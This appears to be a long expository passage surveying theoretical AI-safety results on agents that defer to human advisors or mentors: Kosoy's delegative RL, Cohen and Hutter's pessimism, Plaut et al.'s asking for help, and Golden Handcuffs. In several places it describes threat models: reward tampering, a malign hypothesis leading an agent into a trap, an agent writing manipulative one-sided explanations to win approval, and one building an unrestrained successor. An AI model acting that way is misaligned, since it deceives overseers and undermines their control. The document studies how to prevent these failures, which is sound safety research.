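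When each state comes up only once, the designer can look at the direction of the errors. Suppose the advisor makes 20 mistakes in different states, and in 16 of them the chosen action is riskier than the best one. If riskier and safer mistakes were equally likely, the chance of 16 or more would be 0.6%. But the comparison must account for the available actions. If three out of four wrong actions are riskier, even random mistakes will be riskier 75% of the time. The designer should also choose which direction to test beforehand, because after enough tests some direction will look suspicious by chance.

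Some errors disappear as the advisor gains experience, so comparing early choices with late ones is useful. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a person whose average regret shrinks to zero over time. An observer who always copies this person's last action does almost as well as they do, but can't learn how much better one action is than another. The 5% advisor doesn't improve and keeps losing 0.475 a round.

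Biases about danger need a separate test, because an ordinary record contains few disasters. The designer can put the owner in a realistic simulator and vary the chance of a fall on the shortcut. An owner who plans with γ = 0.999 should stop taking the shortcut when the risk of a fall exceeds 0.1%. Noise makes this change more gradual but leaves its midpoint at 0.1%, while a bias moves the midpoint. The table compares two owners with β = 500, one unbiased and one optimistic with ω = 3.

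| Chance of a fall | Unbiased owner takes the shortcut | Optimistic owner takes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 61% | 62% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 62% |
| 1% | 1% | 56% |
| 2% | under 0.1% | 50% |
| 5% | almost never | 31% |

At the lowest risk the two owners behave identically, so a record from quiet everyday use would not show which one is the optimist. At a risk of 1%, five trials are usually enough to tell them apart, because the optimist has a 98% chance of taking the shortcut at least once and the unbiased owner has a 5% chance. The owner should learn about the risk in the simulator the same way they would at home, since people may respond differently to a risk they have experienced than to a number on a screen.

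## Settings where a sane advisor is not enough

An ε-sane advisor can still be unable to help. Kosoy proved that sanity is enough only when there are finitely many hypotheses, states and actions. With infinitely many states, errors that each look harmless can add up to a large loss. When a disaster is already on its way, or the agent's plans are too complicated to understand, people who are normally good advisors may no longer be ε-sane.

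### Small errors that add up

In November 2017 Kosoy described two worlds in which delegation fails. The agent can take action a, b or c. Actions a and b have no visible effect, but each adds to a hidden count. Action c is a commitment that ends the counting. If the agent commits after τ rounds, it can earn rewards only during the next τ rounds. In World A, the chance of a reward of 1 in each of those rounds equals the share of a among the actions before the commitment, while in World B it equals the share of b.

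With γ = 0.999, the best plan in World A is to take action a for about 693 rounds and then commit. Committing earlier leaves fewer rewarded rounds, and committing later delays the rewards too much. This plan has a value of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The advisor knows when to commit, but until then it chooses a or b with equal probability. Since one of the two is optimal, it takes an optimal action with probability at least 1/2 in every round.

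The agent gets no reward before the commitment in either world, and the advisor tosses the same coin in both. So the agent learns nothing about which world it is in during the first 693 rounds, however often it delegates. Kosoy concludes that the agent can't tell the worlds apart until someone takes c, which is slightly too strong. Suppose the agent takes a 693 times and then delegates. In World A, the advisor commits, because the count is already perfect. In World B, committing would earn nothing, so the advisor tosses the coin again, and the agent learns which world it is in. But by then it has made 693 wrong choices, and it can only reduce their share by taking b for several hundred more rounds.

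| What the agent does | Value in World A | Value in World B |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a 693 times, then commits | 0.25 | 0 |
| Takes a and b equally often, then commits | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Takes a 693 times, then delegates | 0.25 | at most 0.09 |

The agent can do a little better by choosing a or b at random at the start, taking that action 693 times and then delegating. Its expected value is then about 0.17 in each world. No strategy guarantees more, so in at least one world the agent loses almost a third of the available value. Greater patience doesn't help, because the waiting time grows in proportion to the planning horizon.

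### Why the advisor passes the test

Kosoy's definition of sanity for general environments resembles the ceiling on mistakes in the 2017 theorem. The advisor must take some optimal action with probability at least ε, and can take an action that loses value d with probability at most exp(−βd). In World A, one wrong choice loses about 0.25/693, or 0.00036. With β = 100, the advisor may therefore make it up to 96% of the time. Committing in the first round forfeits all reward, so the advisor can do that with probability at most about 1 in 70 billion.

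Kosoy deliberately lets β grow more slowly than the planning horizon. Otherwise the definition would forbid ordinary short-term mistakes and require the advisor to be rational, not just sane.

The definition applies to one action at a time and assumes perfect behaviour afterwards. An advisor who makes 693 choices by coin toss will get about 346 wrong, losing a total of 0.125, half the available value. For a more patient agent, each wrong choice loses less value, but there are proportionally more of them.

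Wasted rounds can add up in a finite environment too, as they did for the robot that never left the hall. But even after a thousand of them, the robot could still set off for the kitchen and earn full reward from then on. With finitely many states, safe actions preserve the agent's long-run value exactly, no matter how many the agent takes, whereas each b in World A lowers that value slightly.

The number of states is infinite because the count has no limit. If the agent had to commit within 1,000 rounds, the 2019 theorem would apply but be of little use. The quantity t̄ in the regret bound would be about 1,000, so the bound would be informative only for an agent that plans so far ahead that a thousand rounds of reward hardly matter to it.

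The theorem in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* covers general environments because it requires the advisor to favour the best action, whereas the coin-tossing advisor has no preference for the agent to detect.

Kosoy considered adding a rule against losses that are small but far in the future, and thought it might be too strict. Kosoy still expected the theory to extend well beyond finite Markov decision processes, at least to finite ones in which the agent sees only part of the state. (Later guarantees for infinite state spaces compare the agent with its advisor instead of with the best policy.)

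### When every delay is dangerous

While a catastrophe threatens, as in the earlier gas leak example, a sane advisor has to respond in the best possible way. Suppose the leak has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an explosion each minute. An owner who takes ten minutes to find the valve, when an expert would take one, adds about 0.09 percentage points to the risk of losing the house, so the owner isn't a sane advisor.

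Preventing catastrophes is what the research is ultimately about, according to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, so in November 2017 Kosoy relaxed the condition by dividing states into safe, dangerous and corrupt ones. A state is dangerous while a catastrophe threatens and safe once somebody has averted it. (In a corrupt state, the agent can no longer trust its information.)

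In a dangerous state, the new condition lets anything happen with a small probability δ per round. The gas may explode, or the advisor may do something terrible. Apart from these exceptions, the advisor has to meet the following requirements, which refer to some optimal plan for ending the danger:

- The advisor takes the plan's next action with probability above ε.
- The advisor never goes from a safe state back into a dangerous one, or from either kind into a corrupt one.
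- The advisor never lowers the long-run value of following the plan, where only rounds in safe states count towards that value.

The owner can now spend ten minutes looking for the valve, because the extra risk falls under δ and the lost minutes don't matter in the long run. But the owner still can't throw away the only wrench that fits it.

In safe states, the original safety requirement still applies in full. Kosoy considers this fairly realistic. It means roughly that the agent can bring about a state of the world that the advisor would endorse and where the agent isn't needed to prevent a coming catastrophe. The agent might even build other systems to keep the world safe and then destroy itself. Its actions would then have no effect, so every choice would count as optimal.

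The resulting bound on regret is of order

δ × t_m^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(−3/4)

where t_m is the average time the optimal plan takes to end the danger. The formula is a simplification for cases where t_m is much shorter than the planning horizon, and where a catastrophe would normally strike within that horizon. It treats ε and the number of hypotheses as fixed.

The bound comes from applying the ordinary theorem to an idealised world without the exceptions, where the agent's regret is of order (t_m(1 − γ))^(1/4). Dividing this by 1 − γ converts it into a number of rounds, which limits how long the agent can stay in danger. Each of those rounds carries a risk of δ, so multiplying by δ gives the added chance of a catastrophe.

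This guarantee is far too weak for the gas leak. Suppose the best plan takes ten minutes, the agent makes one decision a minute, and the planning horizon is ten times the average wait for an explosion. With the omitted constant set to 1, the bound would fall to 10% only if the leak took about 190 years to explode on average and the agent planned 1,900 years ahead.

### A code that the advisor can recognise but not find

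Kosoy illustrates the theorem with an example that works like a bomb with a keypad. The bomb has a secret code of n binary digits, and the keys are 0, 1 and delete. While the display shows fewer than n digits, each key press sets off the bomb with probability δ. Once it shows n digits, pressing 0 or 1 submits them. The right code disarms the bomb permanently, and a wrong one sets it off. The reward is 1 per round until an explosion and 0 afterwards.

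The advisor doesn't know the code but can recognise it. While the display shows fewer than n digits, the advisor presses one of the three keys at random. When the display shows the right code, the advisor submits it with probability ε and otherwise deletes a digit. When the display shows a wrong code, the advisor deletes a digit unless it slips, which happens with probability δ.

Suppose n = 30 and δ = n⁻⁵, which is about 1 in 24 million. There are about a billion possible codes, so an advisor who types at random needs about a billion rounds, and the bomb will almost certainly explode first. Someone who knew the code could type it straight away, with a risk of an explosion of about 1 in 800,000.

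The agent has a short list of hypotheses, each with its own code. It draws one and types its code without asking, because the advisor might press any key while the code is incomplete. But it delegates the decision to submit, because under the other hypotheses the advisor would never submit that code, apart from slips. If the code is right, the advisor will soon submit it. If it is wrong, the advisor deletes a digit, and the agent can type it again or move on to another code. Even if the agent gave each of ten codes 44 chances, it would need only about 1,500 rounds, with a total risk of explosion below 1 in 10,000.

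Kosoy lets n grow, with δ proportional to n⁻⁵ and the planning horizon proportional to n⁶. The advisor's probability of a catastrophe then approaches 1, while the agent's is at most of order n^(−1/4). Making this bound ten times smaller requires an n 10,000 times larger. With 30 digits, the bound would be 43% if the omitted constant were 1, so it greatly overstates the risk in the example with ten codes.

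The agent succeeds because the right code is on its list. Without the list, it would have to search a billion codes, as the advisor would. The example describes a fairly specific case, where the agent has a few good ideas and the advisor can recognise the one that works. Kosoy compares it to Paul Christiano's proposal for an approval-directed agent, an AI that chooses actions by whether its overseer would approve of them. The digits on the display correspond to a plan, and submitting them corresponds to approval.

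### Corrupt states

A corrupt state is one in which neither the advisor nor the reward signal is reliable any more. If the cleaning robot could open its control panel and fix its reward at 1, its rewards would look excellent even though the house stayed dirty. In Kosoy's more drastic example, something has scrambled a person's brain so that they give high rewards.

The agent can't discover a corrupt state by trying it, because the evidence it would collect there is worthless. Kosoy's algorithm therefore treats corruption as a trap. In each hypothesis, the designer replaces all corrupt states with a single inescapable state that gives zero reward. The agent then runs the usual procedure on the modified hypotheses. If opening the panel leads to corruption under some hypotheses and is harmless under others, the agent will delegate before opening it, and the advisor's choices will show which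 group is more plausible.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* requires that the advisor never enter a corrupt state from an uncorrupt one. It also requires any two hypotheses to agree about the reward in every situation that both consider uncorrupt. So the agent must know what the reward is wherever the signal works, though it can be unsure where that is.

Rohin Shah, the editor and main contributor of the Alignment Newsletter, questioned this approach in June 2019. The newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, had summarised Kosoy's paper in the issue *Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety*. Shah thought it very unlikely that an AI would cause an irreversible catastrophe by accident, and was much more worried about one that worked against people on purpose.

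Kosoy replied that most such intentional catastrophes also come from ignorance. An agent that takes over its own reward signal may be acting on purpose, but it does so because it has the wrong model of which states are corrupt. Another example is a hypothesis that itself describes an agent with goals. It could predict everything correctly for a long time, gain the agent's confidence, and then make false predictions that lead the agent into a trap. At that point its predictions would differ from those of the other hypotheses, so Kosoy's agent would delegate. The advisor wouldn't take the fatal action, and the agent would lower the probability of the malign hypothesis. (This requires at least one sound hypothesis to have stayed above the discard threshold until then.)

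Shah agreed that an agent shouldn't explore a state in which someone's brain has been scrambled, but thought the main difficulty was having the right hypotheses in the first place. Kosoy answered that the list of hypotheses should eventually be something like a universal prior, which covers a vast range of possible worlds and favours the simpler ones. Kosoy also argued that any AI powerful enough to cause or prevent a global disaster would need detailed models of people anyway, so modelling the advisor shouldn't be much harder. Shah still expected many more hypotheses to produce capable behaviour than to produce behaviour that is both capable and safe. The 2019 theorem doesn't settle this, since it assumes that the true hypothesis is on a finite list.

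Kosoy acknowledged that the model of corruption is extremely simple. In reality, corruption comes in degrees, and an advisor avoids most but not all of it. Kosoy suggested a softer version, in which the agent rarely falls into traps or accumulates corruption as long as its policy stays close enough to the advisor's.

### Plans the advisor doesn't understand

An advisor that acts sensibly on its own may not do so in the middle of someone else's plan. In a 2018 discussion of Kosoy's research agenda, a commenter asked why anyone should assume that a suitable advisor exists. To tell which actions are catastrophic, the advisor might have to understand much of the AI's reasoning, including its model of the world.

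Kosoy first interpreted this as a problem of hidden thoughts. Suppose an AI imitates an advisor perfectly for an hour and then delegates to the advisor. The advisor can see what the AI has done but not the reasoning behind it, so they may be unable to continue a plan they could have carried out from the beginning.

Kosoy proposed that the advisor keep as complete a written diary of their reasoning as possible. The diary would be part of the environment, so the agent would learn how the advisor uses it and would keep it up in the same way when acting alone. Whoever took over could then read the reasons for everything done so far. The designer might build the rules for using the diary into the hypotheses, along with the assumption that writing in it has no side effects.

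The commenter also worried that if an AI started building a nuclear reactor, an advisor who knew nothing about reactors couldn't be expected to act safely in a half-built one. The AI could first explain its plan in the diary, but the commenter thought this was essentially the same as transparency, the ability to see why an AI does what it does.

Kosoy accepted the comparison but saw an advantage in designers not having to add transparency with a separate technique. An advisor would never build a reactor without having seen an explanation of how it works, and the agent takes only actions that the advisor might take in the same state. So the agent wouldn't build one without an explanation either, and the advisor would never be faced with an unexplained, half-built reactor.

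This is a good answer if the advisor always refuses to act without an explanation. An advisor who sometimes goes along with an unexplained plan out of politeness or curiosity would teach the agent that explanations are optional.

Shah raised a harder version of the problem in 2019. Suppose the AI aims to make as many paperclips as possible and has built a complicated gadget. The advisor doesn't realise that the gadget is a self-replicating nanorobot that will turn everything into paperclips. Shah doubted that delegation would prevent this disaster.

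Kosoy again relied on the advisor's caution. The advisor won't do anything strange and complicated that they don't understand, so the agent can't either. To build the gadget, the agent would first have to write an explanation that the advisor understood and found convincing. That gives some protection from manipulation, because the agent can only write explanations that the advisor could have written.

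Kosoy didn't think this was enough. The agent could write down every argument the advisor might think of for the gadget and leave out every argument against it. Kosoy hoped to strengthen the diary with ideas from *debate*, a proposal in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Shah liked this direction.

The coin-tossing advisor suggests another weakness, which is that the agent checks one action at a time. If each word in the diary is a separate action, the agent can write a text that the advisor would almost never produce. For example, if each of 500 words has a 10% chance of being the advisor's next word, the whole text has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. This lets the agent explain things better than the advisor could, but also build a misleading argument from ordinary words. Under the formal definition, a sane advisor would never write the word that made the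 argument dangerous, but a real person is unlikely to notice which word that is. A diary of unlimited length also has infinitely many possible contents, so the 2019 theorem doesn't cover it.

Shah also asked whether delegation is any safer than having a person review all of the AI's actions, or whether it just makes the review less work. Kosoy said that the current version more or less does the latter, provided the reviewer is conservative enough to reject things like the gadget. The softer version would not draw a sharp line between permitted and forbidden actions. The agent would instead do what the advisor would do on their best day.

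Staying close to the advisor at every step may not be enough. A comment under the post *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* discusses *quantilization*, in which an AI picks at random from the best fraction of the actions a person might take. The commenter thinks this is safe if the result is like a slightly lucky person, but not if the AI repeats the selection at every step. An AI that picks from the best tenth of the options 20 times in a row produces a sequence that a person would produce only once in 10²⁰ attempts. The commenter warns that the result could be an unaligned intelligence that uses human-like behaviour for its own purposes. Kosoy replied that a later version of delegative reinforcement learning avoids the problem by relying on the person to judge expected utility. The advisor would then have to predict how well a plan will turn out, which is difficult without understanding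 the plan.

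## Asking only to match the advisor

When an advisor fails the support condition, or nobody can check whether it holds, the designer can ask only that the agent do about as well as the advisor. Regret is then the advisor's expected reward minus the agent's, so an agent that perfectly copies a mediocre advisor has zero regret.

This target requires much less of the advisor. Kosoy explained why in an exchange with Michael Cohen, a researcher on safe reinforcement learning, under the 2021 post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The post presents a program that learns to imitate a person in a world without resets. The program gives each action a deliberately low probability and asks with the remaining probability. For example, if one plausible model has the person turning left 60% of the time and another has 50%, the program can turn left 50% of the time, turn right 40%, and ask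 the other 10%. There is also a limit on how likely an event can be with the program in charge if it would be unlikely with the person in charge throughout.

Cohen pointed out that the designer of this program only has to guess how much weight the program's initial beliefs give to the true model of the person, and doesn't need to know how often the person takes each unsafe action. Kosoy's algorithms need more, such as a value for ε. Kosoy attributed this to their different goals. Cohen wanted a good imitation of the advisor, while Kosoy wanted near-optimal performance, which the advisor doesn't achieve and which requires stronger assumptions.

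An imitator only has to learn what the advisor does, and every request gives it an example. An agent meant to outperform the advisor also has to learn about actions the advisor rarely takes. It therefore needs an assumption about what it means when it never sees the advisor take an action, and Kosoy uses the support condition.

A program that only imitates can still need to make many requests. A commenter on the post described a case with N equally likely models of the person and N dangerous decisions. At one unknown moment, all the false models agree on the same fatal action, so the program has to ask every time. Cohen accepted that the number of requests can grow this fast, but thought the case was preposterous as a description of the real world.

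### Planning for the worst plausible world

An imitator ignores rewards, so it repeats the advisor's mistakes even when the rewards reveal them. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that uses rewards but is wary of anything new. They call the advisor a mentor. In each round the agent does the following:

1. It ranks its world-models by probability and keeps the likeliest ones until their combined probability exceeds a fixed *pessimism level*, such as 95%.
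2. It finds the policy with the highest value in the worst of these worlds.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how much this mentor would earn in this world.
4. It defers to the mentor if that figure exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if its own worst-case value is zero. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

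Suppose the cleaning robot assigns 90% probability to a world in which water is harmless, 7% to one in which water wrecks the robot, and 3% to others. With a pessimism level of 95%, it considers the first two worlds. Driving onto a wet floor is worth 1 in the first and 0 in the second, while cleaning dry floors is worth 0.5 in both, so the robot stays on dry floors. An agent that maximised average value would drive onto the wet floor. The pessimistic robot would do the same at a level of 85%, because it would then consider only the first world.

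Suppose the robot draws a world and a mentor in which the mentor would earn 0.9, which is 0.4 more than the robot's own worst case. If the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the robot defers with probability 20%. Once the gap has shrunk to 0.02, it defers only 1% of the time.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's own policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring approaches zero. Each time the agent defers, it observes the results of the mentor's behaviour, so its most probable world-models come to make the same predictions about those results. Once even the most pessimistic of them predicts the mentor's rewards correctly, the agent can find a policy that earns at least that much.

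The theorem assumes almost nothing about the mentor. The mentor's policy must be on the agent's list of candidates, which can be infinite, and that is all. The policy can be random, can depend on everything that has happened so far, and doesn't have to be any good. The true world must also be on the agent's list of world-models. That list can be infinite too, and can include every world that a computer program can simulate. (Cohen and Hutter also assume that real rewards always stay above some small positive number, so that a worst-case value of zero forces the agent to defer only finitely often.)

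### Respecting precedent

A sufficiently pessimistic agent also probably never causes an event that has never happened before. The designer doesn't have to describe the event or even think of it, which is useful when the worst outcomes are the ones nobody foresaw.

The proof uses an imaginary world that is identical to the real one until the event happens and gives no reward afterwards. Until then, both worlds produce the same observations, so the agent can't gather evidence that favours the real one. If the pessimism level is high enough, the agent keeps considering the imaginary world. Causing the event is worth zero there, so the agent either finds a better action or leaves the decision to the mentor.

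The chance that this fails at any point in the agent's life is at most

(1 − pessimism level)/(c × w)

where w is the initial probability of the real world, and c is the probability of the imaginary world divided by that of the real one. With w = 1% and c = 1/1,000, keeping the chance below 1% takes a pessimism level of 99.99999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, because this raises w. If it rises to 50%, a level of 99.9995% is enough.

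This partly answers Shah's worry about a dangerous gadget that the advisor doesn't understand. Cohen and Hutter observe that people may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions even if they would never carry it out themselves. Their agent only needs the mentor not to carry out the sequence, whether or not the mentor recognises the danger, and the event to be simple enough for the agent's world-models to represent.

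If the mentor does cause the event, there is a precedent, and the theorem no longer rules out the agent causing it too. An accident-prone mentor is therefore as much of a problem here as for Kosoy's agent. The agent also avoids good things that nobody has done before.

The performance guarantee also has a gap. It compares the agent with the mentor from the agent's current state, so, as Plaut and colleagues point out, it does not account for earlier errors. The designer has to rely on the theorem about precedent to keep the agent out of traps.

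There is no known limit on how long the agent takes to catch up with the mentor, and the calculations are intractable for any rich list of worlds.

An agent can match its mentor's performance without copying the mentor's behavior. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0.5. At every pessimism level, the agent takes the better action more than half the time in the long run, though the theorem doesn't establish that it always does.

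### Asking in unfamiliar situations

A designer can avoid the long list of worlds if the agent can tell how similar two situations are. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024; published at ICML 2025) takes this approach. In each round, the agent sees an input, such as an X-ray, and either acts or asks the mentor. Each round is scored only by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in it.

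Small risks add up in this setting. An agent that runs a risk of 1 in 10,000 per round has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 rounds. The total risk that the agent adds to the mentor's therefore has to shrink towards zero, not just the average loss per round, which is the usual standard in learning theory.

Access to a mentor can't achieve this by itself. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 100,000 short sections. In each section one of two actions is right, and knowing which one reveals nothing about the other sections. An agent that asks 10,000 times in a million rounds can learn the right action in at most a tenth of the sections, and has to guess in the rest. On average, a wrong guess has only a 1 in 400,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about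 32%, even if the mentor never causes one. With 100 million rounds, 215,000 requests and correspondingly shorter sections, the chance is about 8%. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case it falls to zero for any agent that asks in a shrinking share of rounds.

The mentor's behaviour therefore has to follow a pattern that the agent can learn. Suppose a radiologist ignores every spot below a certain size and orders a biopsy for every larger one. If the agent is designed to assume that there is a cut-off, it can settle most cases after a few answers, even though it isn't told the size. Theorists measure the variety in a class of policies by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every combination of actions. For cut-off rules it is 1, because no cut-off rule assigns a biopsy to a small spot but not to a larger one. The theorem requires a finite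 VC dimension and inputs that aren't too concentrated in a few places. If an adversary can pick every input, the class must also have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter condition that cut-off rules on a continuous scale don't meet.

The agent must also be able to transfer what it learns. If the mentor ignored a 3 mm spot, then ignoring a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location should be nearly as safe as what the mentor would do in that case. Plaut and colleagues call this *local generalization*. The extra risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs. The agent needs a reliable way to measure that distance but doesn't need to know L.

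A poorly chosen measure of similarity between states can lead to a fatal mistake. The robot's owner may drive it forward when it is 10 cm from the stairs and stop it when it is 1 cm away. A robot that compares only positions will treat these two states as very similar and drive forward in both.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning rewards

The ICML paper left open whether an agent could also earn high rewards in an environment with traps while asking less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., latest version in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026) shows that it can, even when the number of states is infinite.

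In each state, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. It predicts what the mentor would do, using a learning algorithm trained on earlier answers.
2. It looks for the most similar earlier state in which it asked because the state was unfamiliar, and in which the mentor took the predicted action.
3. If there is none within a certain distance, it asks the mentor and takes the mentor's action. Otherwise it takes the predicted action.
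4. It also asks in a small, randomly chosen share of rounds, to improve its predictions.

A wrong prediction does little damage, because the mentor took the same action in a nearly identical state. If one number describes each state, and we ignore constants and logarithms, an agent with a million rounds ahead uses a distance threshold of 0.001. It makes about 32 wrong predictions, which add a total risk of about 3%. With 100 million rounds ahead, it uses a threshold of 0.0001 and makes about 100 wrong predictions, which add 1%. The total risk falls because the agent applies a stricter test of familiarity.

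A wrong action can spoil all the remaining rounds, so the regret over T rounds is at most about T times this total risk. For states that take n numbers to describe, Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the number of requests are both of order

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

apart from a logarithm in the regret. Both are sublinear, so the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, or exceeds it, and the agent asks in a smaller and smaller share of rounds.

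The agent asks much more often when the number of dimensions, n, is larger. Over a million rounds, it asks in about 3% of them with n = 1 and about 53% with n = 10. Bringing requests down to 1% of rounds takes 100 million rounds with n = 1 and 10⁴⁴ with n = 10. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is barely sublinear when n is large, and expect that records collected beforehand would help a lot. The newer method asks less than the one in the ICML paper, which needs requests in about 10% of a million rounds with n = 1, but the newer method's total risk falls somewhat more slowly as T grows.

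The comparison with the mentor is stricter than Cohen and Hutter's. The mentor and the agent start in the same state and then act separately, so an agent that enters a trap the mentor avoids loses the reward of every remaining round.

The theorem assumes that the mentor follows one policy from a known learnable class, and that each policy in the class assigns exactly one action to every state. It does not require the mentor's actions to be optimal or, formally, safe. An advisor with a fixed bad habit fits this description, though they would be useless to Kosoy's agent as a source of better actions.

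An agent asked only to match its advisor would also copy a fatal habit. In the ICML paper, Plaut and colleagues argue that every high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, people should perhaps avoid the application.

This agent also learns nothing from its rewards. The theorem therefore holds even when the agent can't observe them, but an agent that can observe them still won't use them to improve on the mentor.

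### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, April 2026) returns to an agent that learns from rewards. The design is simpler than Cohen and Hutter's and can use several mentors. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward of −L is possible, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore has much more to lose than to gain by trying something new.

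Suppose L = 1,000, and the agent is sure that action a gives a reward of 0.5 a round. It believes that action b gives 1 a round unless it leads to −1,000 a round forever. It will take b only if it puts the chance of disaster below about 1 in 2,000. If it believed that the worst possible reward was 0, it would take b at any chance of disaster below one half.

The agent hands over to a mentor whenever the best value it can expect is −1 or less. With L = 1,000, this happens if it estimates at least about a 1 in 500 chance of permanent disaster whatever it does. It also hands over at random, with a probability in round t that falls as t^(−1/3). It then picks one of the mentors and lets them act for many rounds in a row, long enough to see whether their approach works.

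These random turns take up much of the agent's early rounds. With γ = 0.99, a turn that starts around round one million lasts about 230 rounds, and the agent acts alone for only about 100 rounds between turns, so the mentors make about 70% of the decisions. By round one billion, which takes about 32 years to reach at one decision per second, their share has fallen to about 26%.

The agent does about as well as its best mentor, or better, in all but a shrinking share of rounds. The number of exceptions in the first T rounds grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). Ebtekar and Cohen choose the best mentor separately for each position the agent reaches. If one owner is good with kitchens and another with stairs, the agent has to match the first in the kitchen and the second near the stairs, so it can do better overall than either of them. As in Cohen and Hutter's result, the comparison starts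 from the agent's current position, and traps need a separate theorem.

That theorem depends on how hard the event is to recognise. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that detects when the event has happened. If L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a constant, the agent never causes the event through its own choice of action until a mentor has caused it. An event that takes 20 more bits to recognise requires an L about a million times as large.

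If L is larger than the minimum, a single slip by a mentor doesn't remove this protection. With an L 1,000 times the minimum, the mentors would have to cause the event 36 times before the agent could choose to cause it. By contrast, Kosoy's 2019 agent takes a single sighting as proof that an action is safe. Golden Handcuffs may therefore suit an advisor who occasionally slips without causing lasting harm, though it doesn't reduce the harm from those slips.

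Doubling L doubles the limit on the expected number of safety handovers, though the limit doesn't grow with the agent's lifetime. With L = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and an initial probability of one in a million for the true world, the limit is about 1.4 million. A large L also stops the agent from achieving anything good that is new and easy to recognise. The agent also won't bring about outcomes that take more skill than any mentor has. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest adding more adventurous mentors, provided somebody can verify that they are safe.

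Nobody can run this agent exactly, because its beliefs cover every world a program can describe, and no computer can calculate them. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor who took over later might be unable to stop the successor.

### The results side by side

The table sets these results beside Kosoy's.

| Result | Assumption about the advisor | Guarantee | Cost |
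|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Takes only safe actions, and some optimal action with probability above ε, under every hypothesis | Close to the best possible reward for a patient agent | Finite list of hypotheses; many delegations if ε is small |
| Cohen and Hutter | Has a policy on the agent's list; must avoid a disaster for the agent to avoid it | At least the advisor's value in the end; probably no unprecedented events | No known time limit; intractable; avoids good novelties |
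| Plaut and colleagues, *Avoiding Catastrophe* | Follows one learnable policy that carries over to similar inputs, and is never certain to cause a catastrophe | Total added risk shrinks to zero | Reliable measure of similarity; many requests in high dimensions |
| Plaut and colleagues, *Safe Learning* | Follows one learnable policy that carries over to similar states | Average reward approaches or exceeds the advisor's | The same, and no learning from rewards |
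| Ebtekar and Cohen | One or more advisors with any policies; all must avoid a disaster for the agent to avoid it | About the best advisor's value in almost all rounds; no simple unprecedented events | Not computable; long turns for the advisors; avoids good novelties |

### One advisor under each guarantee

Suppose again that action a pays 0.5 and action b pays 1. Both are harmless, but the agent doesn't know that about b. One advisor always takes a and earns 0.5 a round. Another takes b 10% of the time and earns 0.55. If the other assumptions hold, the theorems guarantee these long-run rewards per round:

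| Result | Advisor never takes b | Advisor takes b 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | No guarantee | Close to 1 |
| Cohen and Hutter | At least 0.5 | At least 0.55 |
| Plaut and colleagues, *Avoiding Catastrophe* | Safety only | Safety only |
| Plaut and colleagues, *Safe Learning* | At least 0.5 | At least 0.55, if the state determines when the advisor takes b |
| Ebtekar and Cohen, one advisor | At least 0.5 | At least 0.55 |
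| Ebtekar and Cohen, with a second advisor who always takes b | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |

With the first advisor, all these agents are likely to earn 0.5. Kosoy's agent did so in the earlier example, though no theorem guaranteed it. A sufficiently pessimistic agent, or one with a large enough L, will almost certainly not take b, because doing so would be an unprecedented event. The agent in *Safe Learning* copies the advisor. The weaker guarantees let the designer count on the 0.5, but they don't recover the other half of the reward.

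With the second advisor, Kosoy's agent needs to see b only once and can then take it every round. Cohen and Hutter's agent and Golden Handcuffs also learn that b gives more reward and may take it more often than the advisor does, but their theorems guarantee only 0.55. The agent in *Safe Learning* will take b in the same states as the advisor, for example on the one day in ten when the owner does. If the owner chooses at random within a state, the theorem doesn't apply, because it allows only one action per state.

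Adding a second advisor who always takes b helps more than any change of algorithm. Golden Handcuffs can then guarantee a reward close to 1, even if the first advisor never takes b. Kosoy's agent could do as well if each request went to one of the two advisors at random.

### How to choose

A designer with a particular advisor can work through these steps:

1. Check the advisor's safety. None of these agents corrects an advisor who causes disasters. If the risk is too high, find another advisor or don't hand the task to an agent.
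2. Decide whether the advisor's own level of performance would be good enough. If a competent person already does the job, it often will be, and there is no need to estimate ε. Go to step 5.
3. If it isn't good enough, test the support condition in the states where the advisor loses most. If the advisor passes, and a short list of hypotheses covers the plausible worlds, use Kosoy's method.
4. If the advisor fails, look for a second one who takes the better action and is just as safe. The two may meet the support condition together. If there is no such person, the choice is between accepting the first advisor's level and giving up the project.
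5. To match an advisor, find out how many numbers it takes to describe a state and whether small differences between states can hide large differences in danger. If a handful of numbers is enough and the advisor's choices follow a simple pattern, use the method from *Safe Learning*, and work out beforehand how many requests it will make.
6. If the states are too varied for that, Cohen and Hutter's agent and Golden Handcuffs can serve as models for an approximate design, in which the agent hands over whenever a plausible prediction includes ruin. The theorems don't cover approximations, so the designer has to test how well this works.
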